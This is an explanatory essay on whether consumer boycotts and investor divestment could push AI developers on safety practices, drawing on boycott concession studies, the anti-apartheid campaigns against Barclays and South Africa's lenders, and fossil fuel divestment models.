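# Boycotts and Divestment as Pressure on AI Developers

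## What boycotts and divestment are, and how often they work

Boycotts and divestment are ways of pressing a company to change its conduct by withholding money from it. In a boycott, customers stop buying; in a divestment campaign, investors sell their holdings or refuse to provide funds. Organisers usually have no seat on the board and little influence over legislators. They have targeted shops, banks, oil companies and broadcasters, and more recently the developers of artificial intelligence (AI). In 2026 the QuitGPT campaign urged people to cancel their subscriptions to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Whether such campaigns could change how AI developers handle safety depends partly on the AI market and partly on how often companies in general give in, and to which demands. Psychologists, sociologists and management scholars have studied the second question since the 1980s.

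### The levers and how they hurt

A consumer boycott is an organised refusal by individuals to buy or use a company's products until the company changes something. The standard academic definition, by the psychologist Monroe Friedman, is looser, covering attempts to achieve some objective by "urging individual consumers to refrain from making selected purchases" (quoted in Makarem and Jae, 2016). On this definition a boycott exists once somebody calls for it, even if nobody stops buying, and researchers generally count boycotts this way.

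An enterprise boycott is a refusal to buy by organisations such as companies, advertisers, universities or government agencies. In 2017 advertisers left the Fox News programme *The O'Reilly Factor* after allegations of sexual harassment against its host. Timothy Werner, who studies business and politics at the University of Texas, counts that campaign as a success in UT Austin News' *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (2017). Consumers started the campaign, but it succeeded because advertisers withdrew their money.

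Divestment means selling, or refusing to hold, a company's shares or bonds because of its conduct. Disinvestment, by contrast, is a company's withdrawal of its own operations from a country or business, as when Barclays left South Africa in 1986. In a buycott, people buy from a company to reward its conduct. Chick-fil-A, an American fast-food chain, had its highest single-day revenue when supporters rallied against a boycott over gay marriage.

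Lost sales from a boycott cut a company's revenue directly. Divestment aims to raise its cost of capital, the return it must offer investors and lenders, since a company that fewer people will fund has to offer the rest better terms. Both tactics can also work by damaging the company's reputation. The sociologist Brayden King points out in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011) that a company relies on its image to keep employees, distributors and suppliers, and to ward off regulation. Pressure on a company can also change the law. *A Neglected Mechanism of Social Movement Political Influence* (2014) argues that movements sometimes win a reform by targeting the corporations that oppose it, which weakens the opposition.

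Some campaigns target a company's reputation from the start. The Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, boycotted Heinz's StarKist tuna because the fishing killed dolphins. It wanted the public to connect those deaths with a company that was trying to look health-conscious and caring. The institute's director did not claim that the boycott would hurt Heinz's revenue, according to McDonnell and King's *Keeping up Appearances* (2013).

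Campaigns lose some of their effect in all these channels, a loss called leakage. When one fund sells a share, another investor buys it, and a customer who leaves may go to a rival with the same practices.

### Exit, voice and safety practices

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and staying to press for change "voice". Managers notice exit but may not learn the reason for it. Voice supplies the reason, but managers can ignore it if they think the speaker will never leave. Exit also weakens voice, because the customers who care most about quality, and would have complained loudest, tend to leave first. Hirschman put the boycott on the border between exit and voice because boycotters leave for a stated reason and promise to return once the company has dealt with it.

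Investors face a starker choice, because a shareholder who sells gives up the right to be heard. Under the US rules of the time, anyone who had held $2,000 of a company's stock for a year could put a proposal to its annual meeting (McDonnell, King and Soule, *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, 2015). Of 1,181 proposals on social issues put to the 250 largest US companies between 2006 and 2014, only four won a majority, and even a majority seldom bound the directors. A losing vote can still have an effect. In 2011 shareholders asked McDonald's to replace its foam cups and lost, but according to Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015), the vote was large enough to get the company's attention, and its US restaurants began using paper cups within two years.

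With AI developers, the conduct at issue is mostly their safety practices, the steps they take to limit harm from their models. The companies that matter most are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general models. Before a release, a developer can test whether a model would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives its users. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch what the training misses. It can protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft. It can also let outside experts examine the model, and delay the release if tests go badly. Some of these measures cost a developer far more than others. Publishing test results takes some staff time, while holding back a flagship model for months may lose it customers to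 competitors.

### When a company concedes

The price matters because a company that looks only to its own interest will concede when

L + R > C

L is the profit the company expects to lose by refusing the campaign's demands, including any rise in its cost of capital. R is the expected financial cost of damage to its reputation, through harder recruitment, lost contracts and less friendly regulators. C is the cost of meeting the demands.

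An imaginary developer has $10 billion in annual revenue and keeps half of each additional dollar as profit. A boycott cuts its revenue by 1 percent for six months. L is then $10 billion × 0.01 × 0.5 (half a year) × 0.5 (the profit margin), or $25 million. Managers estimate R at $50 million, so they expect refusing to cost $75 million.

Suppose the campaign wants the company to publish the safety tests for each new model, which would cost $5 million. The company concedes, because $75 million exceeds $5 million. If the campaign had the same support but wanted a three-month delay of the next flagship model, which would forgo $500 million in profit, the company would refuse. With R unchanged, the boycott would have to push L above $450 million to win the delay, which means taking away more than 18 percent of revenue for six months instead of the current 1 percent.

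The inequality simplifies real decisions. Only losses that a concession would avert belong on the left-hand side, and customers who have grown used to a rival may not return. A buycott reduces L and can make it negative. Conceding may also encourage another campaign, which would add to C. The inequality still helps in interpreting boycott statistics, because it implies that a success rate depends heavily on what the boycotters in the sample asked for.

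### The large samples

In 1985, Friedman published an early count of American boycotts in the 1970s. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) studied boycotts that five national newspapers reported against publicly traded companies. McDonnell and colleagues searched news and press-release wires for boycotts against a random sample of 300 companies that had at some point been on the Fortune 500 list of the largest US firms. *Blacklisted Benefactors* (McDonnell and Werner, 2015) drew its boycotts from six national newspapers.

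| Study | Coverage | Share that ended in a concession |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman (1985) | US boycotts, 1970s | 26% |
| King (2008) | 144 companies, 1990–2005 | 25%, 28% or 37%, depending on the account |
| McDonnell and colleagues | 210 boycotts, 1993–2009 | 22.4% |
| McDonnell and Werner | 213 boycotts, 1990–2007 | about 23% |

Sources differ on King's 2008 figure. NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think* reproduces a summary from King's business school in which 53 of 144 firms (37 percent) conceded. Two later papers, both with McDonnell as an author, cite the same study at 25 and 28 percent. The difference may come from how a concession is defined, or from counting boycotts in one place and companies in another. About one in four is a fair summary of the table, but the last three studies share authors and most of their years, so they must count some of the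 same boycotts and are not independent confirmations.

### Share prices, coverage and reputation

A quarter is surprisingly high if the typical boycott has little effect on sales, as King says in *Do Boycotts Work?* from Northwestern IPR. Shoppers buy out of habit, and the people who boycott are often not customers in the first place. King gives the example of animal-rights activists boycotting KFC.

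In a 2011 study, King tested whether boycotts hurt companies' share prices. King used each company's previous 239 trading days to estimate how its shares normally moved with the market, then predicted their return over the day the boycott was announced and the day after. The abnormal return is the difference between the actual and predicted returns. The data covered 133 boycotts with 189 targets. King analyzed 177 of the targets, excluding those with missing data or with other company news, such as earnings reports, around the announcement.

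On average, their shares fell 0.46 percent below prediction. For a company worth $100 billion, that is a $460 million paper loss to shareholders, but it takes no cash out of the business. The average is also a poor predictor of any one case, because abnormal returns varied across targets with a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points, and ordinary market movements can easily hide an effect of half a point. The average is only barely statistically significant by the usual test.

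King then repeated the analysis for each later day on which a newspaper in the sample mentioned the boycott. The paper found that each article that had already appeared made the market's reaction to the next one worse by about 0.7 percentage points. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) simplified this to a fall of 0.7 percent for every day of national coverage. At first, further coverage was associated with a 0.37 percent rise in the share price, but going from an average amount of past coverage to the most in the sample was associated with a 2.77 percent fall. Few campaigns drew that much coverage, and the average target drew fewer than one further article in the six months after the announcement. King also led an earlier analysis of 342 protests in the *New York Times*, described in BYU News' *BYU study stock prices drop when protests make headlines*. It likewise found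 that shares fell more with more coverage, by 0.1 percent for each paragraph the newspaper printed. The number of protesters made no difference, and boycotts did no more harm than other kinds of protest.

In King's 2008 study, boycotts that received more media coverage also won concessions more often, and the effect was stronger if the company's reputation had recently declined. Earlier falls in sales did not significantly predict the outcome. Similarly, in the 2011 data, a falling share price predicts a concession on its own, but its effect is no longer significant once the number of articles is included in the analysis. Whether those articles were favourable to the company did not matter.

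Coverage raises R in the inequality, most of all for a company whose reputation has just slipped, because another bad story confirms what people have begun to suspect. Reason's *People Are Calling for Fans to Boycott the L.A. Clippers* quotes King's view that companies "already struggling to maintain their previously positive reputations" are more likely to concede to stop further damage. Investors initially give companies in the top tier of *Fortune*'s ranking of admired firms the benefit of the doubt, but newspapers give boycotts against them 4.4 times as much further coverage as boycotts against unranked firms. King advises the top-tier companies to concede early.

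Campaigns can control some of this. Large formal organisations got follow-up coverage at more than ten times the rate of informal groups, and a celebrity's endorsement almost quadrupled coverage. Boycotts that named several companies won fewer concessions. In *Social Protest and Corporate Change*, Dixon and colleagues (2016) studied a different set of campaigns from the 1990s and early 2000s and found that wide-ranging protest succeeded against highly visible firms, and when it was combined with government support or heavy media scrutiny.

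These findings are correlations, however. A vivid, well-documented grievance may both attract reporters and persuade managers on its merits, in which case publicity for a weaker grievance would achieve less than one would expect from these numbers. Lost revenue can also matter. King notes that the civil rights movement's boycotts reduced the revenue of Southern businesses and forced many to integrate. *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (Soule, 2021) reports that Fruit of the Loom, a clothing maker, lost $50 million in sales during a 2009 boycott over the closure of a factory in Honduras. Universities that licensed their names for its clothing were central to that campaign, and a few dozen institutional buyers are much easier to organise than millions of shoppers.

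### Answers short of a concession

A company under pressure can also try to lower R without doing what the boycotters want. McDonnell and King counted companies' press releases about their good works, such as disaster relief, support for schools or environmental programmes, in the six months before and after a boycott. They compared 221 boycotted companies with 221 others of similar size, reputation and past output of such releases. The boycotted companies rose from an average of 2.4 releases to 3.4, while the others issued slightly fewer. Each additional newspaper article about the boycott was associated with a 12 percent higher rate of good-works releases.

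After a boycott, companies talked more about their good works in press releases, but they did not give more. The releases were no more likely than before to announce a donation, and the sums were no larger. None of the releases mentioned the boycott. Companies that already had a habit of publicizing their good works relied on it most, presumably because their publicity staff knew how.

There is some evidence that boycotts affect how politicians deal with the targeted companies. McDonnell and Werner compared the political action committees (the funds through which American companies support candidates) of 203 boycotted companies and 203 matched ones. In the quarter after a boycott, the average target's contributions fell by about 1.6 percent, and the share of its money that politicians returned roughly doubled, rising by 1.6 percentage points. These changes are small, but they were a side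 effect, since only one of the boycotts concerned political giving. The rise in refunds was significant only for boycotts that received more than one article, where it reached 3.4 percentage points.

Refunds rose significantly for companies that issued no press releases about good works, but not for those that issued at least one. Conceding gave no comparable protection. If anything, refunds to companies that conceded rose, although the estimate is not statistically significant. McDonnell and Werner suggest that a concession confirms the accusation, whereas a press release about something else does not. Equally, the companies in the deepest trouble may be the ones that concede. If McDonnell and Werner are right, that is awkward for campaigners, because a press release is both cheaper than a concession and better at limiting the damage.

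The political effect is evidence for the regulator channel. A later version of the study, summarised in Corporations and Health's *Blacklisted Businesses*, also found that boycotted firms received fewer invitations to testify before Congress and fewer government contracts. But companies adapt here as well. A follow-up that Werner describes in UT Austin News found that boycotted firms stayed in politics but moved to tactics that require less disclosure and are harder to trace.

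Symbolic responses sometimes lead to further concessions. McDonnell and colleagues followed their 300 companies for seventeen years and found that those facing more boycotts and shareholder proposals were more likely to set up a board committee on social responsibility or begin publishing a social responsibility report. The proportion with such a committee rose from about 13 to 28 percent, and the proportion with a report rose from almost none to about 26 percent. Companies that took these steps, perhaps only to protect themselves, afterwards became more willing to settle with activist shareholders. Producing a report requires staff who understand the subject, some of them former activists, and outsiders can use its figures to hold the company accountable.

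The paper's main example is Nike, which for years denied responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories. Protests followed at more than forty universities that held contracts with the company. In 1999 Nike adopted a code of conduct for the factories, and it carried out over six hundred audits in the next five years. The paper's statistical finding is narrower than this example because it measures how companies treat shareholder proposals and does not directly measure conditions in factories. Even so, it is a reason not to dismiss every boycott that ends without a concession.

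### How far the numbers carry

The one-in-four figure covers only boycotts that reached the national press or the news wires, and most calls for a boycott never do. Even among the boycotts in McDonnell and Werner's newspapers, 70 percent appeared only on the day they were announced. If four boycotts went unreported for each one reported, and none of the four won anything, a 25 percent success rate among reported boycotts would be 5 percent among all boycotts. The true ratio of unreported to reported boycotts is unknown. The data also omit companies that settle when activists first threaten a boycott, which biases the figure downward.

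In a 2011 study, King counted a company as having conceded if, within six months, it publicly acknowledged the boycotters' concerns and promised to meet their demands. This is a generous definition of success, since the study did not track whether companies kept their promises. Soule distinguishes between concrete concessions, symbolic concessions and mere symbolic gestures, and a public promise could turn out to be either of the first two.

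Many of the demands were also easy for companies to meet. Religious grievances made up the largest group in King's data, at 23 percent, followed by racial discrimination at 13 percent and the environment at 11. Toyota withdrew an advertisement that the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson had called racist, and promised to spend more with minority-owned businesses. Disney promoted eight Latino executives. In 1996 the American String Teachers Association called for a boycott of Burger King over a commercial that made cello players look nerdy. A demand to postpone a major product is harder to meet, so by the inequality its chances should be well below one in four, though the samples contain too few such demands to estimate how far below.

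The data are also old. They end in 2005, 2007 or 2009, before social media became the usual place to start a boycott. Launching one now costs almost nothing. Werner contrasts the 213 boycotts that six newspapers reported in eighteen years with #GrabYourWallet, a campaign against companies linked to Donald Trump, which targeted more than fifty companies in about 200 days. Both Werner and King suspected in 2017 that so many boycotts would make each one less effective, and King thought that companies might do better to wait for the news to move on.

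Later research has better data on what customers do, but no new count of how often companies concede. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company’s Bottom Line?* presents a study by Jura Liaukonyte, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu of Goya, a food company whose chief executive praised Trump in 2020. Calls for a boycott dominated social media, but Goya's sales rose by 22 percent as supporters bought more. The increase disappeared within three weeks. Danye Wang tracked store visits and card spending at more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020 and found that consumer pressure rarely succeeds because shopping habits are hard to change, according to the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*. The marketing scholar Yakov Bart, whom Mello-Klein (2023) cites in *Do boycotts against McDonald’s and Starbucks work?*, thinks market power makes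 this even harder.

Wang's study suggests that shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power over a company than its customers do. According to Kellogg Insight's report on King's research, shareholder activism affects a company's long-term financial performance more than boycotts do, because analysts assume that shareholders know the business from the inside.

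## Apartheid South Africa: customers, shareholders and banks

Apartheid was the system of racial segregation and white minority rule that South Africa's National Party built after it won power in 1948. It ended in 1994 with the country's first election open to all adults. Opponents abroad urged foreign companies to leave, expecting that a shortage of foreign capital would force the government to change.

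Customers, shareholders and lenders withheld different things, at different times and with very different results, though people often remember the campaign as a single successful boycott. British bank customers helped push Barclays out of South Africa in 1986. American universities and pension funds sold billions of dollars in stock, with hardly any visible effect on share prices. In 1985 foreign banks, acting mainly to get their money back, brought on a financial crisis in five weeks.

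### Customers: the Barclays boycott

Barclays owned Barclays National, for years the largest bank in South Africa. Britain's Anti-Apartheid Movement began to target Barclays when it was helping to finance the Cabora Bassa dam in Mozambique, then a Portuguese colony. Nobody has found an exact starting date for the campaign. AAM Archives' *The Disinvestment Campaign* dates it to 1970 and counts 16 years, while Skovgaard's *Subpolitics and the Campaign against Barclays’ Involvement in South Africa* counts 18. The demand that Barclays sell its South African business hardly changed in that time.

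Activists picketed Barclays branches, disrupted annual meetings and published a yearly "shadow report" on the bank. At the start of each academic year they also urged new students not to open accounts there, according to South African History Online's *Disinvestment moves by two major companies*. New students were a good target because they could easily choose another bank, while existing customers were much harder to move. In 1977 the student union at King's College London stopped accepting Barclays cheques in its shops and bars. Little more than a month later, according to Branch's *The Anti-apartheid movement and King’s*, students flooded a union meeting and overturned the ban because it inconvenienced Barclays customers.

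Barclays' share of British student accounts fell sharply, though sources differ on how far. Pagano (2012), in *Will pay prove to be Barclays' next 'apartheid' row?*, writes that it nearly halved, to 15 percent, by the mid-1980s, but names no source. Branch gives 17 percent, the lowest of the major British banks, but takes the number from a 1985 campaign poster. The fall itself is better attested than either figure, since *Renegotiating Responsibility* (Skovgaard, 2018), a dissertation that draws on the bank's archive, also describes a marked loss of student business.

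Students have little money, but losing them mattered to a large bank because they go on to earn salaries and take out mortgages, and people seldom change banks. If a bank's share of each new intake drops from just under 30 percent to 15 percent and nobody switches later, it will have about half as many graduate customers a generation on. Banks evidently saw students as future customers. Rodwell, in *Students get fresher treatment at Barclays*, describes Barclays later courting students with interest-free overdrafts, while a rival, TSB, called them an important market.

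Even so, the lost student accounts cannot explain the sale by themselves. The president of the National Union of Students claimed that Barclays had lost 12,000 accounts because of two years of campaigning. If each would have earned the bank £40 a year for 30 years, the total would be £14.4 million, or roughly $20 million at the exchange rate of the time. Barclays lost far more than that by leaving. In November 1986 it sold its remaining 40 percent of Barclays National for $265 million, less than the market value, and had to take payment in "financial rands", a restricted currency for foreign investors that was worth less than half the ordinary rand. The Los Angeles Times' *Barclays’ Exit Biggest Pullout Yet in S. Africa* put the effective price at about $113 million, for assets worth around $300 million.

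Barclays' chairman, Timothy Bevan, said that the bank had suffered "a noticeable but not significant loss of business". He added that the decision to sell was commercial but rested on the political and moral situation. The South African bank's managing director, Chris Ball, said more bluntly that protests in Britain and new American sanctions had triggered the sale. Its chairman, Basil Hersov, said that Barclays' leaders in London no longer thought South Africa worth the trouble it caused the bank in other countries.

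Much of that trouble came from organisations. *Barclays Shadow Report 1986* (1986), by End Loans to Southern Africa, a group that campaigned against bank lending to the country, lists some that left. The charity Oxfam withdrew an account worth £43 million, and Oxfordshire County Council decided to move one worth £500 million a year, partly over South Africa. In February 1985 New York City introduced a law withdrawing city funds from banks that lent to the South African government, and Barclays began an urgent review of its New York operations. The bank had £12 billion of assets in the United States and wanted to expand there. Boycotts by organisations threatened its growth in a way that losing student accounts did not.

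Meanwhile the South African business had become much less valuable. Bevan admitted in August 1985 that its share of Barclays' profit had dropped from 16 percent in 1983 to 1 percent, because of weaker earnings there, a falling rand and growth elsewhere. Skovgaard gives 2.5 percent at the time of the sale. C, the cost of conceding in the inequality L + R > C, had fallen by more than four-fifths in three years. Barclays had refused the same demand for over a decade while the South African business was earning it good profits.

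The bank had also been reducing its stake in Barclays National for some time, from 100 percent in 1971 to 64 percent in 1978 and 40.4 percent in 1985. The boycott cannot explain all of this, because a South African government commission had told Barclays to reduce its holding. By 1985, investors seem to have wanted Barclays to leave South Africa. End Loans to Southern Africa reported that the bank's shares rose 15 pence one August morning on rumours of a complete withdrawal, then lost about half the gain when the bank announced only a smaller stake. The group chose days that suited its argument, but the pattern fits what Bevan said about profits.

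The boycott probably brought forward a sale that was becoming attractive anyway. It also raised R, the damage to the bank's reputation, which the number of lost accounts doesn't fully measure. A Barclays manager complained in 1981 of having to deal with activists nearly every week, and questions about South Africa took up most of the bank's annual meetings.

After Barclays left, the movement turned to Shell, which was helping South Africa get around an oil embargo. Shell's share of the British petrol market fell by nearly 7 percent in the late 1980s, according to AAM Archives, but the company stayed in South Africa. Campaigners also lost a means of pressure in 1988, when the High Court ruled that a London council's boycott of Shell was unlawful.

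### Shareholders: the Sullivan Principles and divestment

In the United States the campaign centred on investors. Hampshire College in Massachusetts sold its shares in companies with South African operations in 1977, and many universities, churches, cities and public pension funds followed. The University of California, one of the largest of these institutions, voted in 1986 to divest about $3 billion.

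Many investors did not start by selling everything. They used a code of conduct, the Sullivan Principles, to decide which companies they could keep. Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia who sat on the board of General Motors, drew it up in 1977. Companies that signed agreed to:

- desegregate their canteens, toilets and workplaces
- treat employees of all races equally
- give equal pay for comparable work
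- train black and other non-white workers for better jobs
- promote more of them into management
- improve housing, schooling and health care outside work

Consultants graded the code's signatories every year, so a fund could hold the companies that did well and sell the rest. In Hirschman's terms, the code let investors use the threat of exit (selling their shares) to support voice (pressing managers for change). It gave managers a specific way to keep an investor, which a demand to leave South Africa did not.

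The code changed how companies treated their staff, but it could not give those staff the vote. Manas Buthelezi, the Lutheran bishop of Soweto, compared employment reforms at Barclays to furnishing a prisoner's cell when someone could open the gate. Sullivan came to a similar view, and in 1987, with apartheid still in place, he abandoned the principles and called on American companies to withdraw.

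Did the selling hurt the companies? Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, looked for an answer in share prices. They used an event study, the method that King later applied to consumer boycotts. In its usual form, the calculation is:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the share usually responds to the market, and α is its average return when the market does not move. For example, if the average abnormal return across many companies is clearly negative when legislators move towards sanctions, investors expect the news to cost those companies money.

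The study found that news of political or shareholder pressure, and announcements that companies were leaving, had little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations or on South Africa's own financial markets. Its explanation is that most of the companies did very little business there. It also found weak evidence that institutions held more of a company's shares after it withdrew. If that is right, some institutions had been avoiding these companies, but other investors had been willing to hold the shares at much the same price.

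An effect is also hard to detect when companies have little at stake. For example, if companies each earned 1 percent of their profit in South Africa, and news made them 20 percentage points more likely to lose all of it, their shares should fall by 0.2 percent. But a single share can easily move 1.5 percent on an ordinary day for unrelated reasons. Averaging over 100 companies cuts that noise to about 0.15 percent if their movements are independent, and a fall of 0.2 percent is still too small to distinguish reliably from chance. The effect of a vote in Congress is even harder to detect because the vote affects every company on the same day, along with any other news that moves similar shares together. The study is therefore good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one.

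An event study can miss effects for other reasons too. It detects only surprises, so if investors have expected a withdrawal for months, the share price has already adjusted by the day of the announcement. It cannot easily detect harm that builds up over years, such as difficulty recruiting graduates. Opposite effects can also cancel out, because a company that leaves loses its South African profits but also gets rid of the protests.

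Of the campaign's effects that share prices would not show, the most important was political. Skovgaard quotes Piers Telemacque, a former member of the National Union of Students, who said that nobody expected to bankrupt the regime and that the aim was to delegitimise it. Arguments over university endowments kept apartheid in the American news, and South African History Online credits student demonstrations with helping to bring about the sanctions Congress passed in 1986.

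More than 70 American companies left South Africa between January 1985 and November 1986. However, according to Hirsch (1989), in *The Origins and Implications of South Africa's Continuing Financial Crisis*, the wave of withdrawals seems to have begun before the sanctions movement revived in late 1984. It included West German companies, which faced much weaker movements at home. Falling profits were reason enough for many of them to leave.

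### Lenders: the 1985 debt crisis

South Africa imported much of its machinery and relied on foreign money to pay for it. By the early 1980s that money came increasingly as short-term loans, which fall due within a year. Hirsch reproduces the central bank's figures:

| | 1980 | 1984 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign debt, US dollars | $16.9 billion | $24.3 billion | $23.5 billion |
| Foreign debt, rands | R12.6 billion | R48.2 billion | R60.1 billion |
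| Debt as a share of GDP | 20% | 46% | 50% |
| Short-term share of debt | 49% | 68% | 72% |

The debt grew by 39 percent in dollars between 1980 and 1985 but almost fivefold in rands, because the rand collapsed. The price of gold, South Africa's main export, had peaked at $850 an ounce in 1980 and then fallen. South African banks had borrowed abroad short-term and lent the money at home for longer, so they could repay only if foreign lenders kept renewing the loans.

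The crisis broke after months of revolt in the black townships. On 20 July 1985 the government declared a state of emergency, and shares on the Johannesburg exchange lost R11 billion in a week. On 31 July the American bank Chase Manhattan announced that it would not renew its short-term loans to South African borrowers or make new loans to the private sector. Another American bank followed the next day, and others did so during August. British banks started to hold back on lending in mid-August, and soon even German and Swiss banks refused to replace the lost loans.

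On 15 August President P. W. Botha gave a speech that lenders had hoped would promise reform. The speech offered the black majority nothing, and the next morning the rand fell by 20 percent. On 27 August the rand reached a record low of 35 US cents, and the government closed the stock and currency markets. The head of the central bank flew to London, New York and Washington to ask for help but got none. On 2 September South Africa suspended repayment of about $10 billion of its $14 billion in short-term debt, an arrangement known as the standstill.

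Lenders could do this because a borrower has to repay a loan that is not renewed, whereas a company loses no cash when a shareholder sells its shares. A borrower with $14 billion due within a year has to find the dollars, and each bank that demands repayment leaves less for the others. Even a bank with no opinion about apartheid then has a reason to get out early.

Hirsch, who supported financial pressure on the regime, still thinks the banks acted mainly because they worried about getting their money back, and less because of activists. In March 1985 the American bank Citibank had described South Africa's external finances as "in total chaos". German and Swiss banks, which faced far less pressure from campaigners, also declined to put in more money that August. A heavily indebted country could run out of willing lenders without any boycott, as Mexico had in 1982.

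Activists probably influenced which bank withdrew first and how fragile the debt had become. American banks faced the strongest campaigns, and 85 percent of their South African lending was short-term, compared with 57 percent for British banks and 31 percent for German ones. Short-term loans between banks were easier to hide, because they were unpublished, and easier to end. Relying on them made South Africa more vulnerable to a run. Fear of default would also have made lenders prefer short loans. Chase had given up its own operations in South Africa about fifteen years earlier, under political pressure at home.

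Based on the evidence above, I think ordinary credit risk explains most of the run, while activism helps explain why it started in New York.

After the crisis began, campaigners could add to its cost. In 1986 End Loans to Southern Africa leaked documents showing that Canada's Toronto Dominion Bank was offering two South African banks up to $24 million in credit, at rates as much as 1.25 percentage points higher than it had charged before. The publicity forced Toronto Dominion to cut its ties.

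The lenders' pressure soon weakened. In early 1986 the creditor banks agreed to wait for most of their money in return for a first payment of $500 million and about one percentage point more interest, or about $100 million a year on $10 billion of frozen debt. In 1987 they settled for terms that Hirsch calls very gentle, apparently without making any political demands. By then a wider state of emergency had suppressed protest and television coverage of it. Swiss and German banks took a growing share of the remaining business, an example of leakage. Most banks that stopped lending also kept providing trade credit, which financed most of South Africa's imports and exports. A senior South African finance official said that losing access to it would have put the country on a barter system overnight.

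### Did outside pressure end apartheid?

Changing a company's conduct is easier than changing a government's. The Barclays boycott won its immediate demand when Barclays sold its stake in its South African bank, but the buyers were the mining giant Anglo American and two associated companies, which got the stake cheaply. Ball expected little change in the bank's daily work. Barclays also still had loans caught in the standstill, and activists threatened to continue the boycott until it cut its remaining links. The South African government had lost a foreign investor and some prestige, but the bank was still operating in the country.

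A campaign over AI safety would usually seek to change the developer's own practices, so the Barclays sale is a closer precedent than the fall of apartheid. The precedent is limited, though, because the business Barclays sold earned only 2.5 percent of the bank's profit, and giving that up is much easier than delaying a company's main product.

Whether foreign pressure moved the government is still in dispute. Hirsch made the case for it in 1989, before the outcome was known. Without new foreign loans, South Africa had to earn more from exports than it spent on imports to repay its debts. Whenever the economy began to grow, imports rose, and the authorities had to raise interest rates to stop the boom. White living standards suffered along with black ones, and business leaders began to call for reform. In May 1989 the head of the central bank warned that economic reform would be useless without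 political reform, and that growth could not exceed 2 percent if capital kept leaving at the same rate. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk legalised the African National Congress, the main liberation movement, and released its leader, Nelson Mandela.

Opponents of sanctions argued that growth would do more to undermine apartheid, by giving black workers more skills and bargaining power. Barclays defended its presence this way for years. The government's behaviour in 1986 partly supports each side. It promised reforms in January and lifted the limited state of emergency in March, just before the debt talks concluded, which suggests that it cared what lenders thought. But soon after the talks it imposed a harsher state of emergency.

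The other causes are hard to separate from foreign pressure. A weak gold price would have squeezed the economy even without sanctions, and in 1988 it helped cut the country's reserves by 28 percent in seven months. But countries with good credit can usually borrow to get through a fall in export prices. South Africa had borrowed to get through a crisis after the Sharpeville massacre of 1960, when police killed 69 protesters and capital fled. American loans restored confidence, and a decade of rapid growth followed. No such rescue came after 1985, although by then the country was also a poorer investment.

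Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto in October 1986, too late to have caused the debt crisis. The act made recovery harder by banning certain new loans, but it exempted trade credit. Barclays' chairman cited the mood in Congress as one reason for leaving South Africa.

Revolt inside South Africa is the most likely underlying cause of apartheid's end. It made the country harder to govern and frightened lenders, and television pictures of it drove protest abroad. Foreign pressure then made it harder for the government to hold out. The collapse of the Soviet bloc in 1989, only months before de Klerk acted, also weakened the government's argument that majority rule would bring communism. With only one country to study and so many changes at once, no one can say with confidence how long apartheid would have lasted if the banks had renewed their loans.

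## Fossil fuel divestment and the cost of capital

In 2010 students at a few American universities began asking their administrators to sell shares in coal, oil and gas companies, as an earlier generation had done with companies that operated in South Africa. The campaign became widely known in 2012, when the environmental activist Bill McKibben wrote an article about it for *Rolling Stone*. *The Economic Geography of Fossil Fuel Divestment* (Cojoianu, Ascui and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 1,027 institutions with $8.05 trillion in assets had pledged to divest by January 2019. The news site Common Dreams later reported that another 120 institutions, with $1.4 trillion, had joined in less than two years.

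The $8 trillion is the total size of the institutions' funds, which is far more than the value of the shares they sold. S&P Global pointed out that only a fraction of the money was in fossil fuels and that many funds had dropped only coal. Economists have since calculated how much such sales should cost a company and tested the result against share prices and bank loans.

### From selling shares to changing a company

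A company receives money for a share only once, when it issues it. After that, investors trade the share among themselves in what economists call the secondary market, and a fund that divests gets its money from the buyer. Selling can therefore hurt the company only indirectly, through the share price:

1. Some investors refuse to hold the shares, so the remaining investors must hold more of them than they otherwise would.
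2. The remaining investors agree to this only if the price falls, which gives them a higher expected return.
3. The company must offer the same higher return to anyone who buys new shares, so its cost of capital rises.
4. Some of its projects no longer earn enough to justify their cost, and the company drops them. Alternatively, it changes its conduct to win the lost investors back.

Suppose an oil company is considering a $1 billion project that would earn $85 million a year indefinitely. At a cost of capital of 8 percent, the project is worth $85 million ÷ 0.08, or about $1.06 billion, and the company goes ahead. At 9 percent, it is worth only $944 million, and the company drops it. To stop the project, divestment would have to raise the cost of capital from 8 percent by more than 50 basis points (half a percentage point).

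When some investors divest, the share price falls because fewer people share the risk. Everyone who owns oil shares loses money when oil crashes. If all investors own a few, nobody loses much, but if some refuse to own any, the others have more at stake and want a higher return for the added risk. *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) models this for the whole stock market. In the model, a polluting company can win back the investors who shun it by paying for cleaner technology, and it does so if the cleanup would cost it less than the higher cost of capital.

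A close relative of their model, from Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, gives the number of companies that reform:

n = mN − m(1 − m) × d / b

N is the number of polluting companies at the start, m is the fraction of investors who divest, and d is what it costs one company to become clean. The last symbol, b, measures investors' reluctance to take on more risk: it is the extra profit per company that they demand for each additional company they hold. If 100 companies could each clean up for $125 million and b is $1 million, the results are:

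- With 10 percent of investors divesting, the formula gives a negative number, which means that no company reforms.
- At 20 percent the answer is exactly zero.
- At 30 percent about 4 companies reform.
- At 50 percent about 19 do.

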